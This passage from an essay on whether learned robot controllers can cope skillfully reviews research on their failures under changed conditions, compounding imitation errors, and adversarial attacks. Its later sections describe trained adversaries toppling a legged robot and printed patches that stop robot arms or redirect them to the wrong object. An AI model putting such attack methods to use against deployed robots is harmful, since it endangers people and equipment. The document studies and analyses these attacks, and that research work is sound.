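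The order of difficulty varies between models, though. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a model called ABot-M0 scores 94.9 percent under changed lighting, 65.7 with a moved camera and 60.8 from a new starting pose. The model in *Leap-VLA* (2026) shows roughly the opposite pattern, scoring 77.2 percent with a moved camera and 68.4 from a new starting pose but only 53.5 under changed lighting. Its developers suggest that it relies on geometry and motion and has adapted too closely to the colors and brightness of its training images. *StellaVLA* (2026) describes a design that helps with one kind of change but barely with another. Its model receives an example demonstration along with the current image. It outscores a comparable model by 23.5 points when the camera moves, but by only 0.1 points when the objects move, because the example shows them in their old places.

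More varied training helps, but mainly with the conditions that were varied. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on about 20,000 additional simulated recordings, which included moved cameras but no new starting poses. The success rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent with moved cameras, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent with new starting poses. Cui and colleagues tested a model trained in the same way on a fault not visible to the cameras, in which every command to the arm was rotated. It succeeded 66.3 percent of the time, no better than the ordinary OpenVLA-OFT at 67.3 percent. The same fault hardly affected another model, X-VLA, which outputs the pose the hand should reach instead of the next step toward it. This may let it keep correcting its movement.

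One new approach does much better when the task itself changes. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a general-purpose language model that can also read images, using rewards on simulated robot tasks and no demonstrations. In another test built on LIBERO, the model succeeded in 57.4 percent of trials on new tasks in familiar scenes, compared with 0.75 percent in published results for π₀.₅. On the original LIBERO tasks, π₀.₅ does better, scoring 96.9 percent in Cui and colleagues' trials, compared with 74.4 percent for Tang and colleagues' model.

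This is awkward evidence that robots are capable of skillful coping, because the model writes out a chain of reasoning before every movement. It handles unfamiliar situations by deliberating, as Rousse and Dreyfus think experts do, but it also deliberates in familiar ones.

### Small repairs

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, found that a controller that fails when the camera is moved can need very little new training to recover. This suggests that the move did not destroy its ability to carry out the task, since restoring a lost ability should take a lot of training. They suspected that a new viewpoint mainly disrupts the part of the model that encodes images, rather than the part that turns the encoded image and the instruction into movement. In their simulated tests, π₀.₅ succeeded in 93.5 to 96.2 percent of trials with changed lighting,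 textures or image noise, but in only 48.5 percent from new camera positions.

To test their suspicion they froze the whole model and inserted one correction between the two parts:

F̂ = (1 + γ) ⊙ F + β

F is the encoded image, which has 2,048 features at each position. The correction multiplies each feature by its own factor and adds its own constant, using the same factors and constants for every image. It therefore has about 4,000 adjustable numbers, in a model with more than three billion. Li, Zhang and colleagues fitted these numbers using a single demonstration of each task from the new viewpoint, and success rose from 48.5 to 87.1 percent. A larger correction inside the image encoder, with 4.7 million adjustable numbers, raised success to 90.8 percent, about the same as conventional retraining with a hundred times as many adjustable numbers.

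Four thousand numbers seem far too few to encode how to grasp, stack and open drawers, so the model could probably still produce the right movements but was receiving a distorted description of where things were. People looking through prisms that displace their view also miss what they reach for at first, though they adapt without anyone retraining them. The repair was less complete on LIBERO's longest tasks, where success reached 70.0 percent. It addresses only a change in how the scene looks, so it would not correct an arm that fetches the soup when someone asks for tomato sauce.

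Heo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without adjusting the controller. They used a separate network to redraw each image as if from the original camera before passing it to π₀.₅, and average success in simulation rose from 69.9 to 94.5 percent. The method requires the positions of both cameras, which the controller never had. Training can also reduce the dependence on camera position in advance. Huang and colleagues paired simulated images of the same moment from two cameras and penalized their model for responding to them with different movements. With its wrist camera still off, π₀.₅ improved from 16.8 to 87.2 percent success on moved cameras. When the penalty compared images of different moments, as a control, success was only 25.8 percent, so the benefit came from learning that two views can show the same situation.

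### Tests on physical robots

Physical tests are fewer and smaller, but like the simulations, they show that success rates fall when the camera moves. Li, Jiang and colleagues trained π₀ and another model, GR00T N1.7, on five household tasks such as wiping a table and putting a cup in a bowl. The training data already covered five camera positions, with 100 demonstrations of each task from each position. They then rotated three test cameras around the robot's base and ran 20 trials for every combination of task, camera and angle, or 300 per model at each angle. π₀ succeeded in 63.3 percent of trials with the cameras unrotated, 53.3 percent after a rotation of 5 degrees, 39.3 percent after 10 and 16.0 percent after 15. GR00T N1.7 fell from 64.7 to 14.7 percent over the same range.

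The effect varied by task. After a rotation of 10 degrees, GR00T N1.7 still pushed a cabbage into place in 65 percent of trials, the same as before, but its success rate at moving a banana fell from 48.3 to 13.3 percent. Li, Jiang and colleagues also built versions of both models that estimate the camera's position from the image and plan movements relative to it. At 15 degrees, these versions succeeded in 29.3 and 33.0 percent of trials, about twice as often as the originals.

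Heo and colleagues trained π₀.₅ on four physical tasks, then moved one of its cameras and ran each task ten times. The arm still moved near the right object, but then failed to grasp it or put it down in the correct spot. With redrawn images, it did about as well as it had from the original viewpoint. Huang and colleagues tried their paired training on three physical tasks, with ten trials for each task and camera placement. Success from placements not in the training data rose from 53.3 to 74.4 percent. Li, Zhang and colleagues report that their repair also worked on five physical tasks, but give no success rates for individual tasks.

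Shortcuts that involve objects also appear on physical robots. In an experiment from *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, π₀.₅ and a second model, OTTER, learned to control an arm to give a carrot a quarter turn and to move a banana back by 5 centimeters. Both models did this almost perfectly, but they failed when the researchers swapped the movements so that the arm had to turn the banana. In training, the object alone had been enough to predict the movement, so the models did not need to learn that a banana can be turned too.

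The most encouraging physical result comes from Tang and colleagues. Their reasoning model, trained only in simulation, controlled a real two-armed robot of a kind it had never controlled before. It had to push blocks into a row or lift an object by 10 centimeters, and it succeeded in 60 percent of 30 trials, though with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 75 percent. The same language model without the robot training never succeeded. All of these physical tests involved arms handling objects within reach, in setups that the researchers had prepared. They provide little evidence about how such a controller would perform in an unfamiliar kitchen, or how a walking robot would perform on unfamiliar ground.

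### Dependence on particular cues

How often these controllers fail depends on both the controller and the condition that changes. π₀ succeeds in most trials with foggy images but in very few from a new starting pose, and Leap-VLA's model struggles with lighting that ABot-M0 handles easily. If the controllers had learned only to repeat their training, one would expect them to fail about equally whenever conditions changed. It is more plausible that each controller relies on particular cues and fails when a change disturbs them. Those cues depend on its sensors, its training data and the form in which it outputs movements.

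The second premise of the argument from brittleness is therefore true only if restricted to the claim that many learned controllers fail badly under some changes that a person would consider minor. The failures also differ in how much they support the critic. Failures with a moved camera are among the most dramatic but also the easiest to repair. Failures from a new starting pose or with a displaced can of soup count against the robot even on the weak reading of what coping requires. The swapped instruction may be the most damaging case, because the arm moved fluently and grasped the can securely but did not respond to what the situation called for.

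## How small errors grow in behavior cloning

A controller can also fail when nobody has moved the camera or changed the instruction, because its own small mistakes compound and create a distribution shift. This bears directly on coping, because the ability to sense that one is off course and get back would stop the compounding, and that ability is central to Hubert Dreyfus's account of skilled action.

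### From one slip to the next

Suppose an engineer uses behavior cloning to train a controller on recordings of a good player steering a kart around a track in a video game. The player stays near the middle of the track, so nearly every recorded image shows the view from there. When the controller drives, it turns slightly too late in a bend, and the kart drifts toward the outer edge, where the view is unlike those in the recordings. The controller still produces a steering angle, but it had little training on such views, so the angle is close to a guess. If the guess is poor, the kart moves nearer the edge, where the view is even less like the recordings. The player would have known how to steer back but seldom had to, so the recordings contain few examples of it.

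A program that sorts photographs does not have this problem, because misreading one photograph has no effect on which one comes next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that in imitation the mistakes can add up to a cost that grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as follows:

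J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J is the average total cost of a run, π is the learned controller, π* is the demonstrator, and T is the number of steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. The controller's error rate, ε, is how often it chooses a different action from the demonstrator in the situations that the demonstrator gets into. Over T steps, the probability of at least one slip is at most Tε. A slip can spoil every remaining step, adding at most T to the total cost. Multiplying these two limits shows that J(π) exceeds J(π*) by at most T²ε.

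The effect of a slip depends on what the controller does next. The table compares three imaginary controllers that all slip in 1 percent of steps while they are on course. Each step spent off course counts as a mistake, and the figures are averages.

| Controller | Mistakes in 100 steps | Mistakes in 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers at once | 1 | 2 |
| Has a 10 percent chance of recovering at each step | 8.4 | 17.4 |
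| Never recovers | 37.2 | 114.3 |

A controller that never recovers is still on course after t steps with probability 0.99^t, so its average number of mistakes is the sum of 1 − 0.99^t over all the steps. The bound allows for 100 mistakes in 100 steps, which is pessimistic even for this controller. All three controllers have the same error rate in familiar situations, so an engineer who only compared their actions with the demonstrator's recordings could not tell them apart. Doubling the length of the task roughly doubles the number of mistakes if a controller has even a modest ability to recover, but triples it if the controller never recovers. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the mistakes of a controller that never recovers nearly quadruple, from 4.9 to 18.8, as the square in the bound suggests.

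Ross and colleagues observed the problem in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off. A person demonstrated the steering, and the controller set the steering angle five times a second from a shrunken image of the screen. Recording more laps did not reduce falls, because the laps were similar and gave the controller little chance to learn how to recover. In Super Mario Bros., where a planning program was the demonstrator, the cloned controller often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. More demonstrations did not help, because the planner always jumped from some distance away and its demonstrations never included the view from right beside the obstacle.

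For a robot arm, starting in an unfamiliar pose is much like drifting into one. This may be part of the reason π₀ succeeded in so few trials when its starting pose changed.

### Corrections in the learner's own situations

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects the demonstrator's corrections in the situations the learner gets into. Engineers train a controller on ordinary demonstrations, then let it act. For each situation it reaches, the demonstrator supplies the action they would have taken. The engineers add these examples to the original ones, retrain the controller on all of them and repeat the process. In the racing game, when the controller steers toward the edge, the engineers now collect many views of the edge, each paired with the right way to steer.

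Each round in the racing game added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. After 15 rounds of DAgger the kart never fell off the track, but with an earlier method of Ross and Bagnell's it still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. In the other game, Mario eventually learned to get unstuck. DAgger helps less where mistakes have little influence on what comes next. One program read handwritten words a letter at a time, using its previous guess as a clue to the next letter, and DAgger raised its accuracy only from 83.6 to 85.5 percent.

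The controller that learned to stay on the track was just a weighted sum of pixel values plus a constant. It had the same form before and after the corrections, so it had lacked the right examples, not an ingredient that only a more complicated system could have.

The corrections also lead to a better bound:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Here ε is the error rate in the learner's own situations, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately. If the demonstrator can always get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. With u = 3, an error rate of 1 percent and 100 steps, the extra cost is at most 3, compared with 100 under the older bound. But some mistakes can't be undone by any demonstrator, such as knocking a glass off the table. If such mistakes are possible, u may be as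 large as T, and the new bound is no better than the old one. The two error rates may also differ, since the learner's situations are often more varied than the demonstrator's and harder to learn.

Hoffmann and Patni's comparison of a cloned controller to the kitten on the trolley only partly applies to DAgger. The learner moves for itself and receives data on where its own choices lead, although the demonstrator still supplies the right response. Supplying it may be hard for the experts the Dreyfus brothers describe. The driver on the off-ramp responds well because she is driving, and she may do worse if she has to say how hard to brake while somebody else controls the car.

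### When longer tasks are no harder

Quadratic growth is not inevitable even without corrections. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a controller heavily for giving a low probability to an action that the demonstrator took. Assuming that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, they proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

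J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

In this formula, J is the average reward of a run rather than its cost, R is the most reward a run can earn, |Π| is the number of candidate controllers training chooses from, and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task does not appear in the formula. Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and there are a million candidates. Then 1,400 demonstrations are enough to ensure, with 95 percent confidence, that the controller earns on average at most about 0.1 less than the demonstrator, whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000.

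The result assumes that one of the candidates matches the demonstrator exactly and that the controller uses the same adjustable numbers at every step, as most networks do. If every step earns its own reward, R grows with the length of the task, so the loss can still grow in proportion to that length, though no longer with its square. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the candidates, DAgger-style corrections cannot improve on this result, but they warn that their theory may leave out practical advantages of corrections. In their experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the gap between controller and demonstrator did not widen as the tasks got longer.

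The proof considers the probability that the controller and the demonstrator disagree at least once during a run. Until they first disagree, both would produce the same run, so this probability is the same whichever of them is in control. Training on complete demonstrations directly reduces this probability. Foster and colleagues assume the worst case after a disagreement, in which all of the reward is lost.

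Their guarantee therefore concerns how rarely the controller makes an error. It doesn't require any ability to recover, so a controller could satisfy it and still be as helpless after an error as Mario was beside his obstacle. A robot might complete very long tasks reliably because it rarely makes errors, and an observer who saw only the successes could easily assume that it can correct itself, though it had never needed to.

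### Exponential growth in stable systems

Robot arms raise a further difficulty because their movements are continuous. A controller for a board game can choose exactly the same move as the demonstrator, but one that outputs a joint angle will nearly always be slightly off, even if it imitates the demonstrator very closely. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, argue that this makes the guarantee of Foster and colleagues unattainable for deterministic demonstrators. However, the simulated walker's movements were also continuous, so the difficulty does not show up in every task.

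Simchowitz and colleagues proved that small errors can grow exponentially even in a stable system, where the effect of any push shrinks by a constant factor at each step. They constructed tasks that are stable both when the system is left alone and when the demonstrator controls it. Their result covers any method of learning from demonstrations that yields a smooth, simple controller. A smooth controller's output changes gradually with its input, and a simple controller responds only to the present state, with either no randomness or the same randomness everywhere. For any such method, on at least one of these tasks, the error in use exceeds the error achievable on the demonstrations by a factor that grows in proportion to 1.05^T, up to a limit. Here T is the number of steps, so 1.05^T is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

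The proof uses two systems, A and B, that the learner cannot tell apart. The state of each has two coordinates, but the relevant demonstrations vary only in one of them and look identical in both systems. Let x be an error in the other coordinate and let a be the strength of the learner's response to it. In one version of the construction, the error at the next step is

- (a + 1.5)x in system A
- (a − 0.875)x in system B

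The error shrinks only if a lies between −2.5 and −0.5 in system A, and between −0.125 and 1.875 in system B. No value lies in both ranges. The best compromise, −0.3125, makes the error grow by about 19 percent per step in either system, so an error of one millimeter would grow to almost a meter after 40 steps. The demonstrators avoid this problem because each uses the value that suits its system and removes the error at once.

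Doing nothing can also fail, even though both systems settle down if left alone. The learner still has to copy what the demonstrator does in the coordinate that varies, and this removes an interaction between the two coordinates that had been keeping system A stable. With a = 0, the error in system A then grows by half at every step.

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a task of this kind. As training continued, the cloned controller's error on held-out demonstrations fell while its error in use rose. Random movements that ignored the state did worse than the learned controllers at first but eventually outperformed them, because the stable system damped the movements' effects.

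The theorem has several exceptions. Ordinary cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. The proof's construction also may not apply to a controller that has a memory, switches abruptly between responses, or varies its randomness with the situation. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with an easier problem, in which the learner knows how fast an error grows but not whether its sign flips at each step. A controller with a memory can act once, observe how the error changed, and respond correctly from then on. Another controller could alternate between the two possible responses, one of which has to be right. Both return to the target within a few steps, but only the controller with a memory learns anything about the system, as Merleau-Ponty's organist does when he tries the pedals.

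Simchowitz and colleagues proved that, for systems that are unstable when left alone, no method that learns only from the demonstrator's normal performances can prevent errors from growing exponentially in the worst case, whatever kind of controller it produces.

These theorems apply to any learner with the same data and restrictions, so a critic should be careful about using them against robots. A person who had seen only those demonstrations, and had to choose one fixed response in advance, could do no better. But people can usually try something, see what happens and adjust. The theorems therefore count against a particular way of training and running a controller.

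### Action chunking

Many controllers now use action chunking, which means they predict several movements at a time and carry them out before using a new observation. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that chunking can prevent exponential growth in error if the system is stable without feedback. If the chunks are long enough and the controller would be stable on its own implicit model of the system, the error in use is at most a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task lasts. The chunks can be fairly short, because the required length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system.

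A cloned controller can react to its own errors in the wrong way, and each wrong reaction can produce a larger error, much as a pilot's corrections sometimes make an aircraft's swings worse. Ignoring new observations during a chunk helps because the system's own stability has time to shrink the error before the controller reacts again.

To check this explanation, Zhang and colleagues trained controllers on a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool. They varied how many movements the controllers predicted and, separately, how many the arm carried out before the next observation. Carrying out slightly more movements between observations improved success drastically, while the number of predicted movements had only a small, temporary effect. The controllers had complete information about the state of the scene, so the benefit cannot have come from compensating for missing information.

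Chunking suits robot arms because they often have a second, faster controller that uses the joint sensors to move the hand to the commanded position. The arm therefore keeps responding to its own joints while it isn't responding to its surroundings. HalfCheetah, a simulated running figure, has no such controller, and chunking made it perform disastrously.

### Demonstrating recovery

Zhang and colleagues also studied a way to include recoveries in the original demonstrations. They add random disturbances to some of the demonstrator's commands before the machine carries them out, so the demonstrator must keep bringing the machine back, and the recordings include the commands that do this. They proved that the learned controller's error in use then grows at most in proportion to the length of the task, even in systems that are unstable when left alone. The result holds if the demonstrator can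 stabilize the system and if the system, the demonstrator's controller and the learned controller are all smooth.

The disturbances can be purely random because the system amplifies them most in the directions in which errors would grow fastest, so those directions get the most examples. In simulations with HalfCheetah, the method did about as well as DAgger, although the demonstrator never saw the learner's mistakes. The recordings had to contain the commands that the demonstrator intended. When they contained the disturbed commands instead, large disturbances ruined the controller. According to the theory, some demonstrations should also be undisturbed, because disturbances shift the machine away from its normal path.

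These results come from games and simulations, where a fall does no damage. On a physical robot, somebody has to let the arm get into a bad position before demonstrating how to recover, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that random disturbances may be undesirable for highly dexterous robots. Cadene and colleagues describe methods in which a person takes over when the robot begins to go wrong, so that the data come partly from the robot's own attempts. Training can then cover the situations that the robot's mistakes lead to, though this doesn't guarantee recovery from every slip.

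### Recovery and responsiveness

Hubert Dreyfus describes recovery as being drawn back toward equilibrium, as when a person shifts her grip on a hammer. A controller that drifts further with every slip lacks this ability, at least in the situations where it drifts.

Failures that grow from small errors are better evidence for the critic than failures caused by moving the camera, which a defender can compare to an organist sitting down at a new organ. No two reaches or laps are identical, so being slightly off course is part of any performance. Even the weak reading of the first premise, which covers only variation within a practiced activity, requires a skilled agent to handle these small deviations.

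However, this evidence applies only to controllers that learned from clean demonstrations and had no other means of recovery. The kart controller learned to recover in 15 laps. It did so by imitating someone else's recoveries, much as a learner driver follows an instructor who says to steer back toward the middle of the lane, and nobody concludes from this that the learner will never be able to drive.

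Action chunking also complicates the argument, because it makes some controllers less likely to fail by making them respond less often to what is happening around them. While it executes a chunk, the robot resembles Dreyfus's mime. People can walk several steps blindfolded, so a brief chunk does not rule out coping. But a critic who infers from brittleness that coping is absent cannot conclude that coping has appeared whenever a controller becomes less brittle. This is consistent with the argument's first premise, that skillful copers handle variation, since something other than a skillful coper could handle it too.

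An experimenter could distinguish a responsive controller from a chunked one by moving the cup while the arm is reaching for it. The responsive controller would change direction almost immediately, while the chunked one would continue toward the old position until the chunk ended, and might then recover well or badly. A success rate measured with stationary cups would not show this difference.

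## Failures found by deliberate search

Researchers can test a robot by dimming a lamp or moving a cup and seeing whether it fails. They can also have a computer search for a disturbance that makes it fail. These disturbances, called adversarial perturbations, are often so small or odd that nobody would have thought to try them. They are some of the most striking evidence of brittleness, but also some of the hardest to interpret.

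### Average and worst-case robustness

Let S(δ) be the probability that a controller completes its task under a disturbance δ, such as a particular series of pushes, and let Δ be the set of disturbances that a test allows. Then

- average robustness is the mean of S(δ) when δ is drawn at random from Δ
- worst-case robustness is the lowest value of S(δ) for any δ in Δ

A robot's failure rate under random pushes can be very different from its failure rate under deliberately chosen ones. A hypothetical walking robot might fall only if ten pushes in a row each come from whichever of four directions it can least resist at that moment. Random pushes would make it fall about once in a million attempts, so it would look almost perfect in any ordinary test. An opponent who could see how the robot was standing and knew its weaknesses would make it fall every time.

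Random trials estimate average robustness and usually miss the worst case. A deliberate search can find a disturbance that makes the robot fall, which shows that the worst case is at least that bad. But a search that finds no such disturbance doesn't establish that the robot is robust, because the search may have been poor.

### Walking robots

The best-known demonstration on a walking robot comes from Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*. They trained an adversary, a second controller, to make the four-legged robot ANYmal fall, and kept each disturbance within limits they considered realistic. ANYmal weighs about as much as a small adult.

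Shi and colleagues began in simulation with a simple controller that had no cameras and had to walk slowly across flat ground. The trained adversary could push the robot's body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis, roughly the weight of a 10-kilogram bag. For comparison, they ran four standard push tests with the same limit: a constant random push, random pushes that changed every two seconds, full-strength pushes in random directions, and a single impact lasting a fifth of a second. None of the four caused a fall in 1,000 trials, but the adversary made the robot fall every time.

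People were not much better than the random tests at finding the weakness. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with joysticks. The volunteers could push it and interfere with its steering commands, but only three made it fall. Their successful attacks took an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds. An adversary limited to roughly a person's information and reaction speed took 1.38 seconds, though it had trained in simulation for much longer than five minutes.

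A second controller was much harder to make fail. It had been used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition, and it rarely fails in the field. This time the adversary could alter the commands for speed and direction, add errors to the robot's estimate of its own orientation and, in simulation, apply small forces to its feet. No single type of disturbance made the robot fall, but any two together did. With altered commands and orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, the robot lost its balance on flat ground, both in simulation and in reality. The researchers stopped the physical test just before the fall to protect the hardware. When the orientation errors were limited to 2 degrees, the robot stayed upright in both settings.

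Shi and colleagues reduced the weakness by retraining the controller in simulation, replacing the usual random disturbances with the adversary's in 5 percent of cases. A newly trained adversary then failed to topple it with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, even while a person gave the physical robot extra pushes. The retrained controller followed its commands about as accurately as before. But this does not prove that no weakness remained, because a search can miss one. In an experiment with the simple controller, retraining against pushes to one side left it vulnerable to pushes to the other, and a new adversary soon found this vulnerability.

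Shi and colleagues also attacked a model-predictive controller that had no learned components and repeatedly calculated its next movements from an explicit description of the robot's physics. With the same limits on commands and orientation errors, the robot fell in simulation under this controller too. This makes it harder for a critic to blame such falls on learning, because a robot that acts on slightly wrong information about its own posture can lose its balance whether or not a neural network chose its steps.

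A controller can also fail without false sensor readings or unusually hard pushes. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) studied simulated games between two humanoid figures, including one in which a runner has to get past a blocker. An ordinary trained blocker won 47 percent of the time. The researchers then trained a new blocker against the same runner, and it won 86 percent of the time. It stayed on the ground, moving its limbs in odd ways, and the runner lost its balance. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won nearly every time, so it had been losing because of how it responded to that information.

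This is close to what Hubert Dreyfus thought experts avoid. On his view, a skilled person is drawn to what matters in a situation, and a person running past someone writhing on the floor would probably slow down or go around. The trained runner had practiced only against opponents that tried to block it in more normal ways, so the strange movements were also a distribution shift, though one that an ordinary test would be unlikely to include.

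### Printed patterns and robot arms

In recent experiments with vision-language-action models, researchers usually place a printed pattern or picture in view of the robot's camera and leave the robot, its network and its instruction unchanged. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a physical arm running OpenVLA with a printed square 18 centimeters wide. The arm put a bottle into a pot in 72 percent of trials without the print and 12 percent with it. Its success at moving a toy tiger from one bowl to another fell from 58 to 8 percent. Each figure comes from 50 trials.

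Other physical tests are smaller, but they show that the arm can fail in different ways. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026), an arm was putting a slice of bread into a basket when the researchers placed a natural-looking picture in view. The arm stopped, resumed when they took the picture away, and stopped again when they put it back. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the arm failed all three attempts at each of three tasks.

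Under attack, an arm may also competently do the wrong task. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) describes an arm that picked up a toy bee in all 15 trials without interference. Given the same instruction but with a printed pattern on the wall, it went for a watch instead in 8 of 15 trials. A rival pattern had this effect in only 4. This resembles the arm that fetched the soup when told to fetch tomato sauce, except that this arm could do the right task without the pattern.

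Wang and colleagues do not report a physical test with an ordinary print in the same place, so some of the loss might come from adding any large, unfamiliar object to the scene. Simulations with the same kind of model suggest that this accounts for only a small part of the loss. Lu and colleagues found that a patch of random noise reduced OpenVLA's average success rate from 76.5 to 71.7 percent, while a pattern found by search reduced it to 0.5 percent. In Han and colleagues' simulations, OpenVLA failed in 23.5 percent of trials with no picture, 39.5 percent with an ordinary picture and 100 percent with a picture found by search.

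Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison for five controllers in *One Patch, Many Policies*. They searched for a pattern using only one controller, FastWAM, then tried it unchanged on the other four. The table gives each controller's success rate, in percent, over 400 simulated trials per condition.

| Controller | No pattern | Random pattern | Searched-for pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
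| FastWAM | 95.50 | 62.25 | 35.25 |
| LaWAM | 99.00 | 92.25 | 41.75 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.50 | 86.00 | 41.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25 | 87.50 | 49.25 |
| π₀ | 93.00 | 76.25 | 24.25 |

The random pattern alone lowered FastWAM's success rate by about 33 points, which is ordinary brittleness, since no adversary chose the pattern. For the other four controllers, the pattern found by search did far more damage than the random one, though nobody had fitted it to them. Such transfer isn't guaranteed. Lu and colleagues' pattern, fitted to OpenVLA, reduced π₀'s success rate only from 92 to 86 percent.

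The damage can also be local. In some of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the robot had to handle two objects in turn, and the pattern lay beneath the second. In 253 of the 290 trials that failed, the robot still handled the first object correctly, so the controller still had much of its skill a few seconds before it failed.

### What the controllers respond to

A critic can take these results as a sign that the controllers perceive the world very differently from us. A person told to put a bottle into a pot might notice a garish printed square on the table but would still see the bottle and the pot. If the square can make the robot lose track of them, perhaps it never saw them as things to pick up and fill, and relied on shortcuts instead.

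A robot can perceive differently from people and still be skillful, just as bats are good at catching moths by listening for echoes. The critic therefore also needs evidence that the robot relies on the wrong details for its task.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) studied networks that classify pictures and argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such details can be good evidence. Suppose y labels a picture x as +1 or −1, depending on which of two categories it belongs to, and f(x) is a feature of the picture, scaled so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the most harmful small change allowed to each picture. They argued that many features are useful but not robust. Training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from using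 these features, and people may be unable to see them.

The main experiment used small pictures in ten categories. The researchers altered each training picture very slightly, so that an already trained network would assign it to a randomly chosen category, and then labeled the picture with that category. To a person, the pictures looked wrongly labeled, with dogs called cats and ships called frogs. A new network trained only on these pictures still classified about 63 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing, so the slight alterations must have contained real information about the categories.

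This account could explain why one printed pattern can harm several controllers, since networks trained on similar data would pick up many of the same fragile features. Lu and colleagues found some direct evidence of this overlap. A single linear formula could predict about 65 percent of the variation in one model's image features from those of another. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a robot fooled by a print was reasonably relying on cues that people can't see, and that did indicate where the bottle was until someone tampered with them.

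The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) thinks this inference from "predictive" to "real" is too quick. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning*, he suggests that some of these features may be artefacts of the interaction between the world and the way the network processes it. He compares them to lens flare in a photograph. The bright spots aren't objects in the scene, and the camera isn't faulty. A viewer might mistake a flare for a second sun, but one who understands how lenses work can use it to tell where the sun is. Buckner argues that we need a similar understanding of networks before we can decide which features to trust and which to discard.

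For the argument from brittleness, the most important difference between Ilyas and Buckner is whether a cue would keep working in new situations. If a texture that people can't see reliably indicates graspable objects in kitchens the robot has never visited, relying on it is an unfamiliar kind of skill. If the texture works only because of how one type of network processes one type of camera image, the robot's success is closer to luck. A success rate on familiar tasks doesn't show which kind of cue the robot is using. Neither does a failure caused by a print, because the print would disrupt both kinds.

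These explanations also fit the robot arms better than the walking robots. The model-predictive controller that Shi and colleagues toppled had no learned features. It received wrong information about its orientation, along with commands that made things worse. We may not need a special theory of neural networks to explain such falls, and they give little evidence about whether a robot sees the world as we do.

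### Could people fail in the same way?

The argument's third premise is that robots' failures differ in kind from those of human experts. Failures found by deliberate search seem to support this premise, because nobody knows of a printed square that makes a cook stop moving until someone takes it away. But nobody has searched for one the way engineers search for patterns that affect robots.

Engineers can copy a controller, return it to exactly the same state and try again as often as they like. In many cases they can also inspect its network to see which change would do the most harm. Han and colleagues also searched without looking inside the network. By default, they allowed 204,800 queries for each picture, each query showing the controller an image and recording the movement it predicts. In one comparison, pictures found with 12,800 queries made the robot fail in 49 percent of trials,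 while pictures found with all 204,800 made it fail in every trial.

With a human subject, 204,800 queries at five seconds each would take about 36 eight-hour days. The subject would get tired, become suspicious and learn from what she had seen, so her responses would change over the course of the search. Searches that involve falling would be even less practical, since no one can knock the same person over thousands of times, let alone millions. Whether people have comparable failures is therefore partly untested. The absence of known cases may mean that people are more robust, or only that their failures are much harder to search for.

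The results from the 100 volunteers strengthen this objection. Together they spent about eight hours trying to topple a simple simulated robot, and 97 of them failed. If theirs had been the only attempts, the robot would have seemed very hard to defeat, even though a better search could defeat it every time. We are confident that people have no such weaknesses mostly because other people have looked for them and found none.

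This objection has limits, because people have always looked for ways to make each other stumble or misjudge a situation. Feints, visual illusions and a few experiments with adversarial images show that they sometimes succeed. An opponent in a fight can also react to every shift of balance, as Shi and colleagues' adversary did. If a few slight nudges could reliably topple a healthy adult, wrestlers would probably have found some of them by now. People are less likely to have found patterns as intricate as the ones that affect robot arms, which would be very hard to find by trial and error.

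A critic can also reply that a search may use only disturbances that the robot would meet anyway. Shi and colleagues compared ANYmal's estimate of its own orientation with motion-capture measurements while the robot walked across a flat indoor floor. The error reached almost 3 degrees, about the limit they gave the adversary, and such errors tend to grow on rough or slippery ground. The adversary's errors also had to change smoothly, as real ones do. The robot's own sensors may therefore produce similar errors in ordinary use, in which case it doesn't matter that nobody can run the same search on people.

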